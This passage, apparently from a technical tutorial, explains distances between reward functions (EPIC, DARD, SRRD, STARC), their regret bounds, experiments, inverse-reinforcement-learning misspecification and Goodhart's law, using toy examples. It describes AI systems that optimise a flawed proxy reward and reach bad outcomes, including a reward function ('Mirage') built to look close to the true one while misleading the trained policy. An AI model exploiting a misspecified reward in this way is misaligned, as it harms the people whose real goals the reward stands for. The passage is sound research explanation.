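C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken, E denotes an average, and S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. The formula takes the reward for a transition, subtracts the average reward for leaving its first state, adds γ times the average reward for leaving its second state, and subtracts γ times the overall average.

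Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts this average, so the two changes cancel. Raising Φ(s′) by 1 adds γ to the reward for arriving at s′ but lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by 1. The formula adds γ times this average, so these changes cancel too. The remaining terms are the same for all transitions, and the formula's overall average term removes them.

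For the delivery robot, give all states and transitions equal weight. The original rewards average 0.5 for leaving the depot, 0 for leaving the shop and 0.25 overall. The trip to the shop therefore has a canonical reward of

1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275.

After shaping, the three averages are 5, −5.5 and −0.25, and the result is the same:

10 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 5 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0.275.

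For all four transitions, both functions have the canonical form (−0.275, 0.275, 0.225, −0.225).

The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical functions, which depends only on their correlation. The coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts. The table below compares three altered reward functions with the robot's original one.

| Change to the rewards | New rewards | Best policy | Correlation without canonicalisation | EPIC distance |
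|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 10 at the shop | (0, 10, −10, −1) | Keep delivering | 0.84 | 0 |
| Potential of −10 at the shop | (0, −8, 10, 1) | Keep delivering | −0.79 | 0 |
| 2 for each step that ends at the shop | (0, 3, 0, 2) | Deliver once, then wait | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Plain correlation rates the harmful bonus far above the harmless potential of −10. EPIC gets this right.

Canonicalisation does not change the EPIC distance when the reward depends only on the state reached and all pairs of states count equally. Suppose an AI chooses one of Mara's four kinds of evening every day, any kind can follow any other, and the reward is that evening's utility. The canonical reward is the utility minus its average, so the EPIC distance from H depends only on the ordinary correlation. This distance is 0.34 for P and 0.38 for Q, but other weights can reverse the order, as they can for correlation.

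### How much regret a given distance allows

Gleave and colleagues prove that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the regret from following the best policy for R_B when the true reward function is R_A is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true rewards under the coverage distribution. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the possible losses over all future steps.

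The constant K measures how well the coverage distribution fits the two optimal policies. For every transition and every point in time, K times the transition's weight must be at least the probability that either policy makes it. If a policy is certain to make a transition that has a weight of 1/50, K must be at least 50. If the transition has zero weight, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. Giving every transition equal weight always works, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

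The 16 is a product of three factors from the proof:

- A factor of 2 converts the EPIC distance into a straight-line distance between the canonical functions, after each is divided by its size.
- Another 2 arises because the proof bounds the regret by two differences in return and adds them.
- A factor of 4 covers the conversion back to the original rewards. The canonical formula has four terms, and none is larger on average than the original reward function.

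The bound can be very loose. For Mara's evenings with equal weights, K is 16 (there are 16 pairs of evenings) and ‖H‖ is 5.48. With γ = 0.9 and P's distance of 0.34, the bound is about 4,700. An AI that maximises P loses 6 every evening, or 60 in total, and even the worst policy loses only 100. The bound would be informative here only if the distance were below about 0.007. It is mainly useful because it guarantees that regret falls to 0 as the distance does, as long as K stays finite.

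A large EPIC distance doesn't imply high regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between reward functions could guarantee this in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and all policies do equally well. (STARC, which compares reward functions within a given environment, also bounds the worst-case regret from below.)

### Predicting trained behaviour in a maze

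Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts results in practice, using a simulated maze in which an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models by four methods. One model learned directly from the true rewards (regression), and another from comparisons between pairs of paths. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from expert demonstrations.

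The team measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward function using transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each model and scored those policies with the true rewards, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to 0 are better.

| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
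|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good models from the two bad ones, and it ranks them in the same order for all three sources of transitions. A rival method that searches for the closest pair of equivalent reward functions was much less stable. With random transitions, it put the states-only model 96 times as far from the true rewards as the comparison model, but with expert transitions, only twice as far. Smaller differences in EPIC distance are less informative. The comparison model is about twice as far from the true rewards as the regression model, yet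 it led to similar returns in the original maze and better ones in the new maze.

The two bad models also show why watching an agent isn't enough. The policies that learned alongside them during training achieved returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true rewards. Only policies trained from scratch on the finished models failed.

EPIC also takes little computation. On a simpler task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most about 0.02 wide. Training policies on the same reward functions took more than four hours.

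### Transitions that cannot happen

Because EPIC draws S, A and S′ independently, its averages include transitions that the environment doesn't allow. This is deliberate, since a transition that is impossible during training may become possible after deployment. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid examples, two reward functions have the same optimal policies as long as the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the functions makes a detour optimal because it avoids a heavily penalised fall. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between the two functions without using any information about slipping.

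With learned reward models, this independence from the environment has a drawback. Suppose the shop has no parking, so the delivery robot must leave as soon as it arrives. A reward model trained on the robot's trips has no data on staying at the shop, so its score for staying could be anything. If that score is 10 and the model is otherwise perfect, the EPIC distance from the true rewards is 0.67. This is true even if only the three possible transitions count in the correlation, because the wrong score still affects the averages.

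Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose the transitions to average over. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the Pearson distance but changes the canonical form to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term remains a weakness, because it pairs S′ with S″ and the agent may be unable to get from one to the other. In the parking example, staying at the shop still enters one of the averages, and the distance is 0.26. That is better than 0.67 but not 0.

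Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent moves to a goal while avoiding other moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. The distances below use transitions from a random policy. Higher returns are better.

| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
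| True rewards | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC rates the comparison model as closer to the true rewards than the regression model, although policies trained on the comparison model did far worse. DARD ranks the two models correctly, but it is hard to tell from its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 how much the return would drop. In Bouncing Balls, training on a shaped version of the true rewards gave better results than training on the true rewards. EPIC and DARD both give a distance of 0 between these two reward functions, so the gain came from easier learning.

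A further test confirmed that impossible transitions were causing EPIC's errors. The team trained another regression model for Bouncing Balls on shuffled data that included such transitions. That model's EPIC distance was 0.014, compared with 0.690 for the ordinary regression model, although policies trained on the two models did about equally well.

DARD is less reliable when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used, the DARD distance between a regression model and the true rewards was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. Making each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. DARD also assumes that the environment will behave after deployment as it does in the transition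 model. If the agent never slips in that model, DARD could miss the kind of difference that EPIC detects in the grid example.

### When only a few transitions have been observed

Even a possible transition may be missing from the data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 by 10 grid. It has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. If researchers have only recorded rewards, not a reward function they can query, most terms in EPIC's averages are missing. The usual estimate still divides by the full number of terms, so shaping no longer cancels.

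Nyanhongo and colleagues measured this effect in a world with eight states, where every transition had a reward of 1 plus random shaping. Exact canonicalisation turns each reward into 0. Over 1,000 simulations, EPIC's estimate for one transition had a standard deviation of 0 when the data included every transition, 2.84 when about a third were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over states that actually follow one another in the data:

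C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂. The first three averages play the same role as EPIC's, but the potentials of S₁ to S₄ remain because these states no longer share one distribution. The last four averages remove those potentials. They also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

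Some of the pairs in the last two averages may still be missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the relative error from leftover shaping is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest absolute potential and Z is the largest absolute unshaped reward. The proof assumes that hardly any transitions are missing from averages where the second state follows from the first. These limits are weaker evidence for SRRD than they look, because the leftover shaping can be as large as about 2M for all three methods. The limits differ because the definition of relative error divides this by Z times the number of terms that remain, which is six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC.

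The experiments are more convincing. They compared samples of rewards, on 20-by-20 grids, from two functions that differed only by shaping, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD's estimate approached 0 with fewer observed transitions than the other methods needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, less than 10% of all transitions appeared in the data, and EPIC did hardly better than a correlation without canonicalisation.

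They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the most similar functions among labelled examples. They tested this in seven settings, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. With hand-specified rewards in StarCraft II, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. However, identifying agents is a different task from predicting regret, and SRRD's advantage was most pronounced for hand-specified rewards. The team had deliberately added shaping to some of these.

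### Transitions that only the optimiser reaches

None of these methods can detect a disagreement about situations that neither the data nor the averages include. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this. It matches the true rewards in their maze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. Experts never go there, and an agent moving at random rarely does. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true rewards was 0.017 with random transitions and 0.00005 with expert ones, so it looked better than any of the learned models. Policies trained on it had a return of −30.4, about as bad as those trained on the worst model in the maze experiment.

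A sample that is too narrow can also make a good model look bad. When the sample came from a randomly moving agent confined to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression model's EPIC distance from the true rewards was 0.705, while one of the bad models had a distance of only 0.558.

Wulfe and colleagues illustrate a limitation of DARD with two reward models for a self-driving car that differ only in how they score collisions. Crashes are rare, so a transition model learned from ordinary driving may never predict one. If the comparison data also contain no crashes, DARD may treat the two reward models as equivalent. Crashes in the data would reveal the difference even if the transition model never predicted them.

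Mara's evenings show the same failure for all three methods. Suppose researchers record her evenings while her phone is being repaired, so A, C and D appear equally often, in every order, and B never appears. For A, C and D, H gives scores of (10, 2, 0), P gives (9, 2, 0) and Q gives (10, 2, 4). EPIC, DARD and SRRD all put P at a distance of 0.01 from H and Q at 0.21. Giving DARD a transition model that includes B wouldn't help, because B would only change an average that is subtracted equally from every reward. Once the phone is back, an AI that maximises P chooses B every evening and loses 6 each time, while one that maximises Q loses nothing.

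Broader data reduce the risk. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 with the mixture of random and expert behaviour, which often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions but leaving out implausible ones, since spreading the weight too widely increases K and loosens the regret bound. Choosing which transitions to cover relies on someone judging correctly what a strong optimiser will do. The bound requires the data to cover every transition that the proxy's optimal policy makes. The surest way to find those transitions is to train that policy, which these distances were designed to avoid.

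## Distances that bound the worst possible loss

A small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, but the distance can be large even when regret would be low. Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), designed to be small when following the proxy can do little harm and large when it can do a lot.

### Soundness and completeness

STARC tracks a harm called *worst-case regret*. Let R₁ be the true reward function and R₂ the proxy, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. A system that optimises the proxy might move from a policy π₁ to any policy π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). Worst-case regret is the largest loss of true return, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), that any such move can cause.

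Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that every move of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

They call it *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that at least one move of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two trivial reward functions. The bracketed term in both formulas is the range of true returns. U and L may depend on the environment, but they must work for every pair of reward functions in it.

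If W is worst-case regret as a share of that range, the two conditions together say that

L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d.

A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss, and complete if a large value always indicates some real disagreement.

### Building a STARC distance

To calculate a STARC distance, one takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise both reward functions.
2. Divide each result by a norm, unless the result is zero everywhere. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, the L2 norm is the straight-line length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value.
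3. Measure how far apart the two results are, for example with one of the same norms.

EPIC and DARD follow the same pattern but canonicalise less. They remove potential shaping but leave in what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. The cyclist's two reward functions for the icy short cut differ in this way. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a positive multiplier. STARC removes all three, so its distance is 0 exactly when the rankings are the same.

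One canonical form that does this is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. Pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be the expected return from state s under that policy. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the states S′ that action a can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Taking this average removes redistribution. Shaping cancels because a potential of Φ(s) lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s).

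For the delivery robot that moves between a depot and a shop, a random policy has a value of 2.75 at the depot and 2.25 at the shop. The trip to the shop therefore gets 1 − 2.75 + 0.9 × 2.25 = 0.275, the same as under EPIC, and the other three transitions also match. The methods give different results when the shop has no parking and a reward model gives a meaningless score for staying there. That score distorts the EPIC and DARD distances. VAL does not use it, because no action leads to that transition, so a model that is otherwise perfect has a STARC distance of 0.

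Another canonical form is the reward function with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ only by shaping and redistribution. It gives tighter bounds on regret and is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found that it required too much computation to use in their experiments.

### Why the bounds hold

The proof of soundness follows the loss from the standardised functions back to the original ones:

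1. If two standardised reward functions differ by at most δ on every transition, their returns differ by at most δ/(1 − γ) under any policy.
2. If the proxy scores π₂ at least as high as π₁, moving to π₂ can then cost at most twice that amount. The proxy may underrate π₁ by δ/(1 − γ) and overrate π₂ by as much.
3. Going back to the original rewards multiplies this loss by the norm from the second step of the construction. Undoing the canonicalisation adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect the loss.
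4. The norm is at most a constant times the range of true returns.

The last step depends on removing everything from the reward function that has no effect on behaviour. The only canonical function that then gives all policies the same return is zero everywhere, so the range of returns is also a norm. With finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a finite list of numbers, and any two norms on such lists are within constant factors of each other.

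Completeness has a geometric explanation. If two functions are some distance apart, the directions in which their returns rise fastest form an angle in the space of visit counts. The achievable visit counts fill at least a small ball, so two policies on opposite sides of it can have the same proxy return. The wider the angle, the more their true returns differ. For lotteries over the four outcomes A to D, the angle is 39° between H and P and 44° between H and Q.

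It follows that any two distances d and d′ with both properties agree up to constant factors. Since d is complete and d′ is sound,

L × d ≤ W ≤ U′ × d′,

so d is at most U′/L times d′, and the same argument works with the roles swapped. Mathematicians call such distances *bilipschitz equivalent*. Every STARC distance is therefore equivalent in this sense to every other, and to any distance that someone may invent later, provided that it is sound and complete.

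### Where EPIC and DARD fall short

The cyclist example also shows how EPIC can have a regret bound and still not be sound. Suppose there is ice half the time, and the cyclist has to choose a route before knowing whether there is any. The true reward is 1 for the safe road in any weather, 20 for a clear short cut and −20 for an icy one. A reward model gives the short cut the correct rewards but gives the safe road −1. The short cut averages 0, so the true function favours the safe road and the model favours the short cut. With only two routes, this is the worst possible disagreement, and every STARC distance puts the two functions as far apart as exact opposites.

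With equal weights, the EPIC distance between the two functions is only 0.035. The 20s dominate the correlation, although they cancel out in every decision. If we replace the 20s with 200s, the distance falls to 0.0035.

Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it multiplies the distance by the size of the true rewards. That size is 14.2 with the 20s and 141 with the 200s, so the product is 0.5 in both cases and the bound does not fall. But the most the cyclist can gain or lose by choosing a route is 1 per trip. Skalse and colleagues argue for judging a loss against this range, not against the size of rewards that average out. They prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment, but they also extend its original bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies.

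EPIC is not complete either. Suppose two reward functions reward only pressing a certain button in a certain room. The first gives 1 if a green light then comes on and 0.1 if a red one does, and the second gives 0.1 for green and 1 for red. Whatever the chances of each light, both functions give higher value to policies that press the button sooner and more often. They therefore rank all policies the same way in every environment, but their EPIC distance is above 0.

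DARD has a similar problem. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Any reward function that gives 0 to the possible transitions makes all policies equally good, but DARD can assign two such functions a positive distance because they score impossible transitions differently. Nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. Its canonical form may rank policies differently from the original reward function, since one of the form's terms depends on both the first and the second state in a way that shaping cannot.

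Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022), in *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, had already criticised EPIC and DARD as ad hoc designs that handle only some of the relevant transformations and fail badly in some settings. They defined a general class of distances, with EPIC as a special case, so that researchers could choose each component for principled reasons. All three also worked on STARC, which relates those choices to bounds on regret.

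### Predicting regret in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They generated 192 environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. An action could lead to about five states on average. For each environment they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions. Some of these functions were mostly zeros, rescaled or shaped. Random functions on so many transitions are almost always nearly uncorrelated, so the team also moved from one function to the other in 16 steps, which produced closer pairs.

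They then calculated each measure's correlation with regret over all the pairs. The table shows the results with L2 for both the norm and the distance, and with the best of the norms they tried.

| Canonical form | L2 for both | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

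With L2 norms, STARC is clearly ahead. Using L1 for both steps raises its correlation to 0.873. The gap narrows when every method uses its best norms, and the highest score then comes from a measure that isn't a STARC metric, because it doesn't remove redistribution. This measure computes distance with a norm that weights each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that such weights have much of the same effect as removing redistribution, because they ignore impossible transitions and count unlikely ones less.

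STARC's more convincing advantage is reliability. It beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance. In the combinations that included a norm, its correlation never fell below 0.707, while EPIC's fell as low as 0.052.

To calculate regret in this experiment, the team took the best policy for each function, measured the loss from using it under the other function, and averaged the two losses. The correlations therefore show how well the distances predict an ordinary failure under full optimisation. They don't test the theorems' guarantees, which concern worst-case regret.

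Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal. They also object that VAL needs the value of a policy in every state, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy, the step these distances were meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues point out that the policy can be fixed and random. In large environments, a neural network can estimate its value from samples.

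They tried such an estimate in Reacher, the simulated robot arm. With the L2 norm for both steps, distances run from 0 for equivalent functions to 2 for opposite ones, and unrelated functions are about 1.41 apart.

| Reward function compared with the true one | Expected relation | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | Equivalent | 0.90 |
| Added reward for a less important target | Similar | 1.26 |
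| Random | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true function | Opposite | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the shaped version should have a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues suspect that the estimate adds up absolute values, so errors in either direction increase it. That would not explain why the opposite function had a distance below 2. Independent errors in the two canonical functions would explain both results, because they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and pull every distance towards 1.41. Either way, a developer who measured 0.9 in Reacher would need a known equivalent for comparison to tell whether the reward model was perfect or seriously wrong.

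### Agreement up to constants

Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. In a later summary, they add that nobody can improve on it without giving up some desirable property. Skalse and Abate call their choice of one STARC metric over another "not very consequential", since all STARC metrics are equivalent up to constants.

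The choice matters a great deal for deciding whether P or Q is closer to H. If A to D are four actions in a single state, and H, P and Q are reward functions, then nothing can be redistributed and shaping only adds a constant. VAL with a random policy therefore only subtracts each function's average from its rewards.

| Measure | P | Q | Closer to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm, L2 distance | 0.67 | 0.76 | P |
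| Range as norm, largest difference as distance | 0.475 | 0.40 | Q |
| Worst-case regret | 6.4 | 6.4 | Tie |

Both distances are STARC metrics. (The middle row uses the range of single rewards. Using the range of returns would multiply both entries by 1 − γ.) The L2 distance is 1.42 times the other distance for P and 1.89 times for Q. Equivalence only requires such ratios to stay between fixed limits, so equivalent metrics can rank the same candidates differently. A ranking is certain to hold under another metric only if the larger candidate distance divided by the smaller exceeds the upper limit divided by the lower one.

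Worst-case regret, which both metrics bound, is 6.4 for both P and Q, so it doesn't break the tie. For P, the worst move is from A, worth 10 on H, to a lottery with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of D, worth 3.6 on H. Both options score 9 on P. For Q, the worst move is from a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, worth 6.4 on H, to D, worth 0 on H. Both options score 4 on Q.

A small distance can also be misleading when the constant U in the bound is large. Suppose H gives 1 to 500 outcomes and 0 to 500 others, and a proxy agrees with H on all of them except one bad outcome, which it scores as 1. The proxy ranks that outcome equal to the good ones, so it allows a move from a good outcome to the bad one, which loses the whole range of H. With L2 as both the norm and the distance, the result is only 0.06 on a scale that goes up to 2. With the range as the norm and the largest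 difference as the distance, it is 0.999. The L2 metric is still sound, but its U has to be at least 15 here. For the metric based on the largest difference, U = 2 is enough for any number of outcomes, because the proxy can underrate one option and overrate another by at most that difference each.

Other metrics can still suit some purposes better than the largest difference. In the random environments, using L∞ for both steps gave a correlation with regret of 0.756, compared with 0.873 for L1. A developer who wants a guarantee needs a metric that reacts strongly to a single large error, but a metric that adds up many small errors may predict typical results better.

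The same example shows why the theorems assume finitely many states and actions. As the number of outcomes grows, the L2 distance caused by one wrong score shrinks towards 0 while the possible loss stays the same, so no single U would work for infinitely many outcomes. VAL can still be estimated in continuous environments such as Reacher, but the proofs don't cover them.

### The worst case and the environment

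Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of regret is fairly strong and suggest that weaker criteria might allow more permissive distances. P and Q tie at 6.4 under the strong notion, but Q beats P under full optimisation, because Q's worst move ends at D, which an AI that fully maximises Q never chooses when A is available. Counting all moves is prudent when nobody knows where a system starts or how far training will take it, but it can be too pessimistic when these are known.

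A STARC distance also applies only to the environment it was computed for. The cyclist's first two reward functions were equivalent only because the short cut was icy half the time. If one of them gave 100 and −100 for the short cut instead of 2 and −2, while the other still gave 0, a fall in the chance of ice from 50% to 49% would make them favour different routes, and the distance between them would then be the largest possible.

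Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the probabilities of moving between states, however small, puts some pairs of reward functions at the maximum distance from each other, even though they ranked all policies the same way before the change. The same is true of a change in the discount factor, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

Skalse and colleagues don't regard this dependence on the environment as a serious limitation, since one can measure the distance in whichever environment the system will be used. VAL needs only samples from that environment, not a full description. That works for a robot going into a known warehouse, but it helps less with a system that developers release to millions of users, or one that changes its surroundings, because nobody can sample its future environment. EPIC is designed to avoid the dependence. Skalse and colleagues show that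 a class of distances like it have a regret bound that holds across all environments with the same states, actions and discount factor. However, the bound is relative to the size of the rewards rather than the range of returns, and none of these distances is sound.

All of these distances also require the true rewards or a substitute for them. Yu and colleagues recommend such distances mainly for offline evaluation with data that include true rewards. STARC can also be used in theorems that cover every possible true reward function, so no one needs to know which one is correct.

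### The cost of a wrong model of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming how the two are linked. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a STARC distance to work out how much harm a wrong assumption can do. They put each reward function in the canonical form with the smallest L2 norm, divided it by that norm, and took half the L2 distance between the results, which ranges from 0 to 1. On this scale, P is 0.34 from H and Q is 0.38, as under EPIC.

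Let f be the assumed link and g the real one. A person with the true reward function R* behaves according to g(R*). The learner looks for a reward function R that explains this behaviour under its own assumption, which means that f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to g if the distance between R and R* is at most ε, whatever R* is. They add three conditions:

- f must also get within ε when its assumption is correct.
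- f must be able to explain every policy that g can produce.
- f and g must actually differ.

If the distance is sound, an AI that optimises the inferred function can lose at most U × ε of the range of true returns.

The Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often, is ε-robust to g if and only if people who follow g act like Boltzmann-rational people whose reward functions are within ε of their true ones. Suppose Mara wants H but, out of habit, acts like a Boltzmann-rational person with reward function P. The learner infers P, which is an error of 0.34, so the model is not ε-robust to this habit for any smaller ε.

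Skalse and Abate's longer treatment corrects the formula for how much a reward function can change before it is more than ε away. For ε below 0.5, any change is acceptable if its L2 size is at most sin(2 arcsin ε), or roughly 2ε, times the size of the canonical function. For H and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.199 × 7.48 = 1.49. Treating B as worth 5.4 instead of 4 is within this limit, but treating it as worth 10 far exceeds it.

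Some errors in the learner's assumptions are harmless. If Mara's β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it infers a function whose differences are half as large as H's, which represents the same preferences. The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to any error in β, and the causal entropy model is robust to any error in the weight it gives to unpredictability.

An error in the discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a loan that brings her 900 now and costs her 1,000 in the next period. To her, the loan is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she takes it about half the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates a loss of 10. To explain why she still borrows half the time, it has to assume she gets a reward worth 10 from being in debt. If the things she really cares about are worth only about 1, this imaginary reward dominates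 the inferred function.

A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the loan is larger. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising behaviour. They prove the same for any error in the assumed chances of moving between states. A distance of 0.5 on their scale means that the canonical functions have a correlation of 0.5. Completeness ensures that such a distance corresponds to a real loss for some pair of policies, whereas an EPIC distance of 0.5 could come from differences that never affect behaviour.

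Even a perfect model of behaviour can lead to the wrong preference if the data are slightly off. A person with β = 0.5 who values one option at 0.001 and another at 0 picks the better option 50.0125% of the time. An observer who underestimates that frequency by 0.025 percentage points infers the opposite preference, which is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy contains small errors.

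The longer treatment notes that the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice, and suggests setting a minimum size. That minimum would have to apply to the canonical function, because a reward function can get nearly all its size from shaping and still express only a slight preference. For the same reason, the 2024 theorem already holds for reward functions of a single fixed size.

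Skalse and Abate conclude that developers should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to learn what people want, and should check the inferred rewards or combine them with other data. They also note that their guarantees have to hold for every possible reward function, including ones with enormous loans. A learner that could rule out such functions in advance might tolerate small errors in the discount factor, as long as it did not also rule out the person's true reward function.

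## How the measured gap depends on the strength of optimisation

An AI can pursue a proxy weakly or strongly, and the better of two proxies under weak optimisation may be the worse one under strong optimisation. *Optimisation pressure* means how strongly a system concentrates on the outcomes its objective scores highest. To vary it, suppose an AI starts with an equal chance of bringing about A, B, C or D, and then weights each outcome by exp(k × proxy score). At k = 0 it picks at random, and as k grows it picks the highest-scoring outcome almost every time. The average true utility changes as follows:

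| k | AI optimises P | AI optimises Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| 0.1 | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| 0.4 | 6.24 | 8.83 |
| 1 | 5.61 | 9.97 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 10.00 |

Under P, true utility peaks near k = 0.4 and then falls back towards 4, because the AI increasingly picks B over A. Under Q, it keeps rising to 10. But P gives slightly higher true utility than Q until k reaches about 0.07.

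P leads early because it has the higher *covariance* with H, which is the correlation before dividing by the standard deviations. At k = 0, true utility rises at a rate equal to this covariance, which is 12.5 for P and 10 for Q. Correlation therefore describes the first small step of optimisation, while regret describes the result of full optimisation. This is why the two measures ranked the proxies differently, with P having the higher correlation and Q the lower regret.

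### Why true return can turn down

People often call this rise and fall Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It represents each policy by its visit counts. The possible visit counts form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction within it. The angle between two reward functions' directions is equivalent, up to constants, to a STARC distance.

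For lotteries over A to D, the shape is a tetrahedron. Each corner is one outcome for certain, and the centre gives all four equal chances. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Starting from the centre, that path passes through these points:

| Point on the path | True utility under P | True utility under Q |
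|---|---|---|
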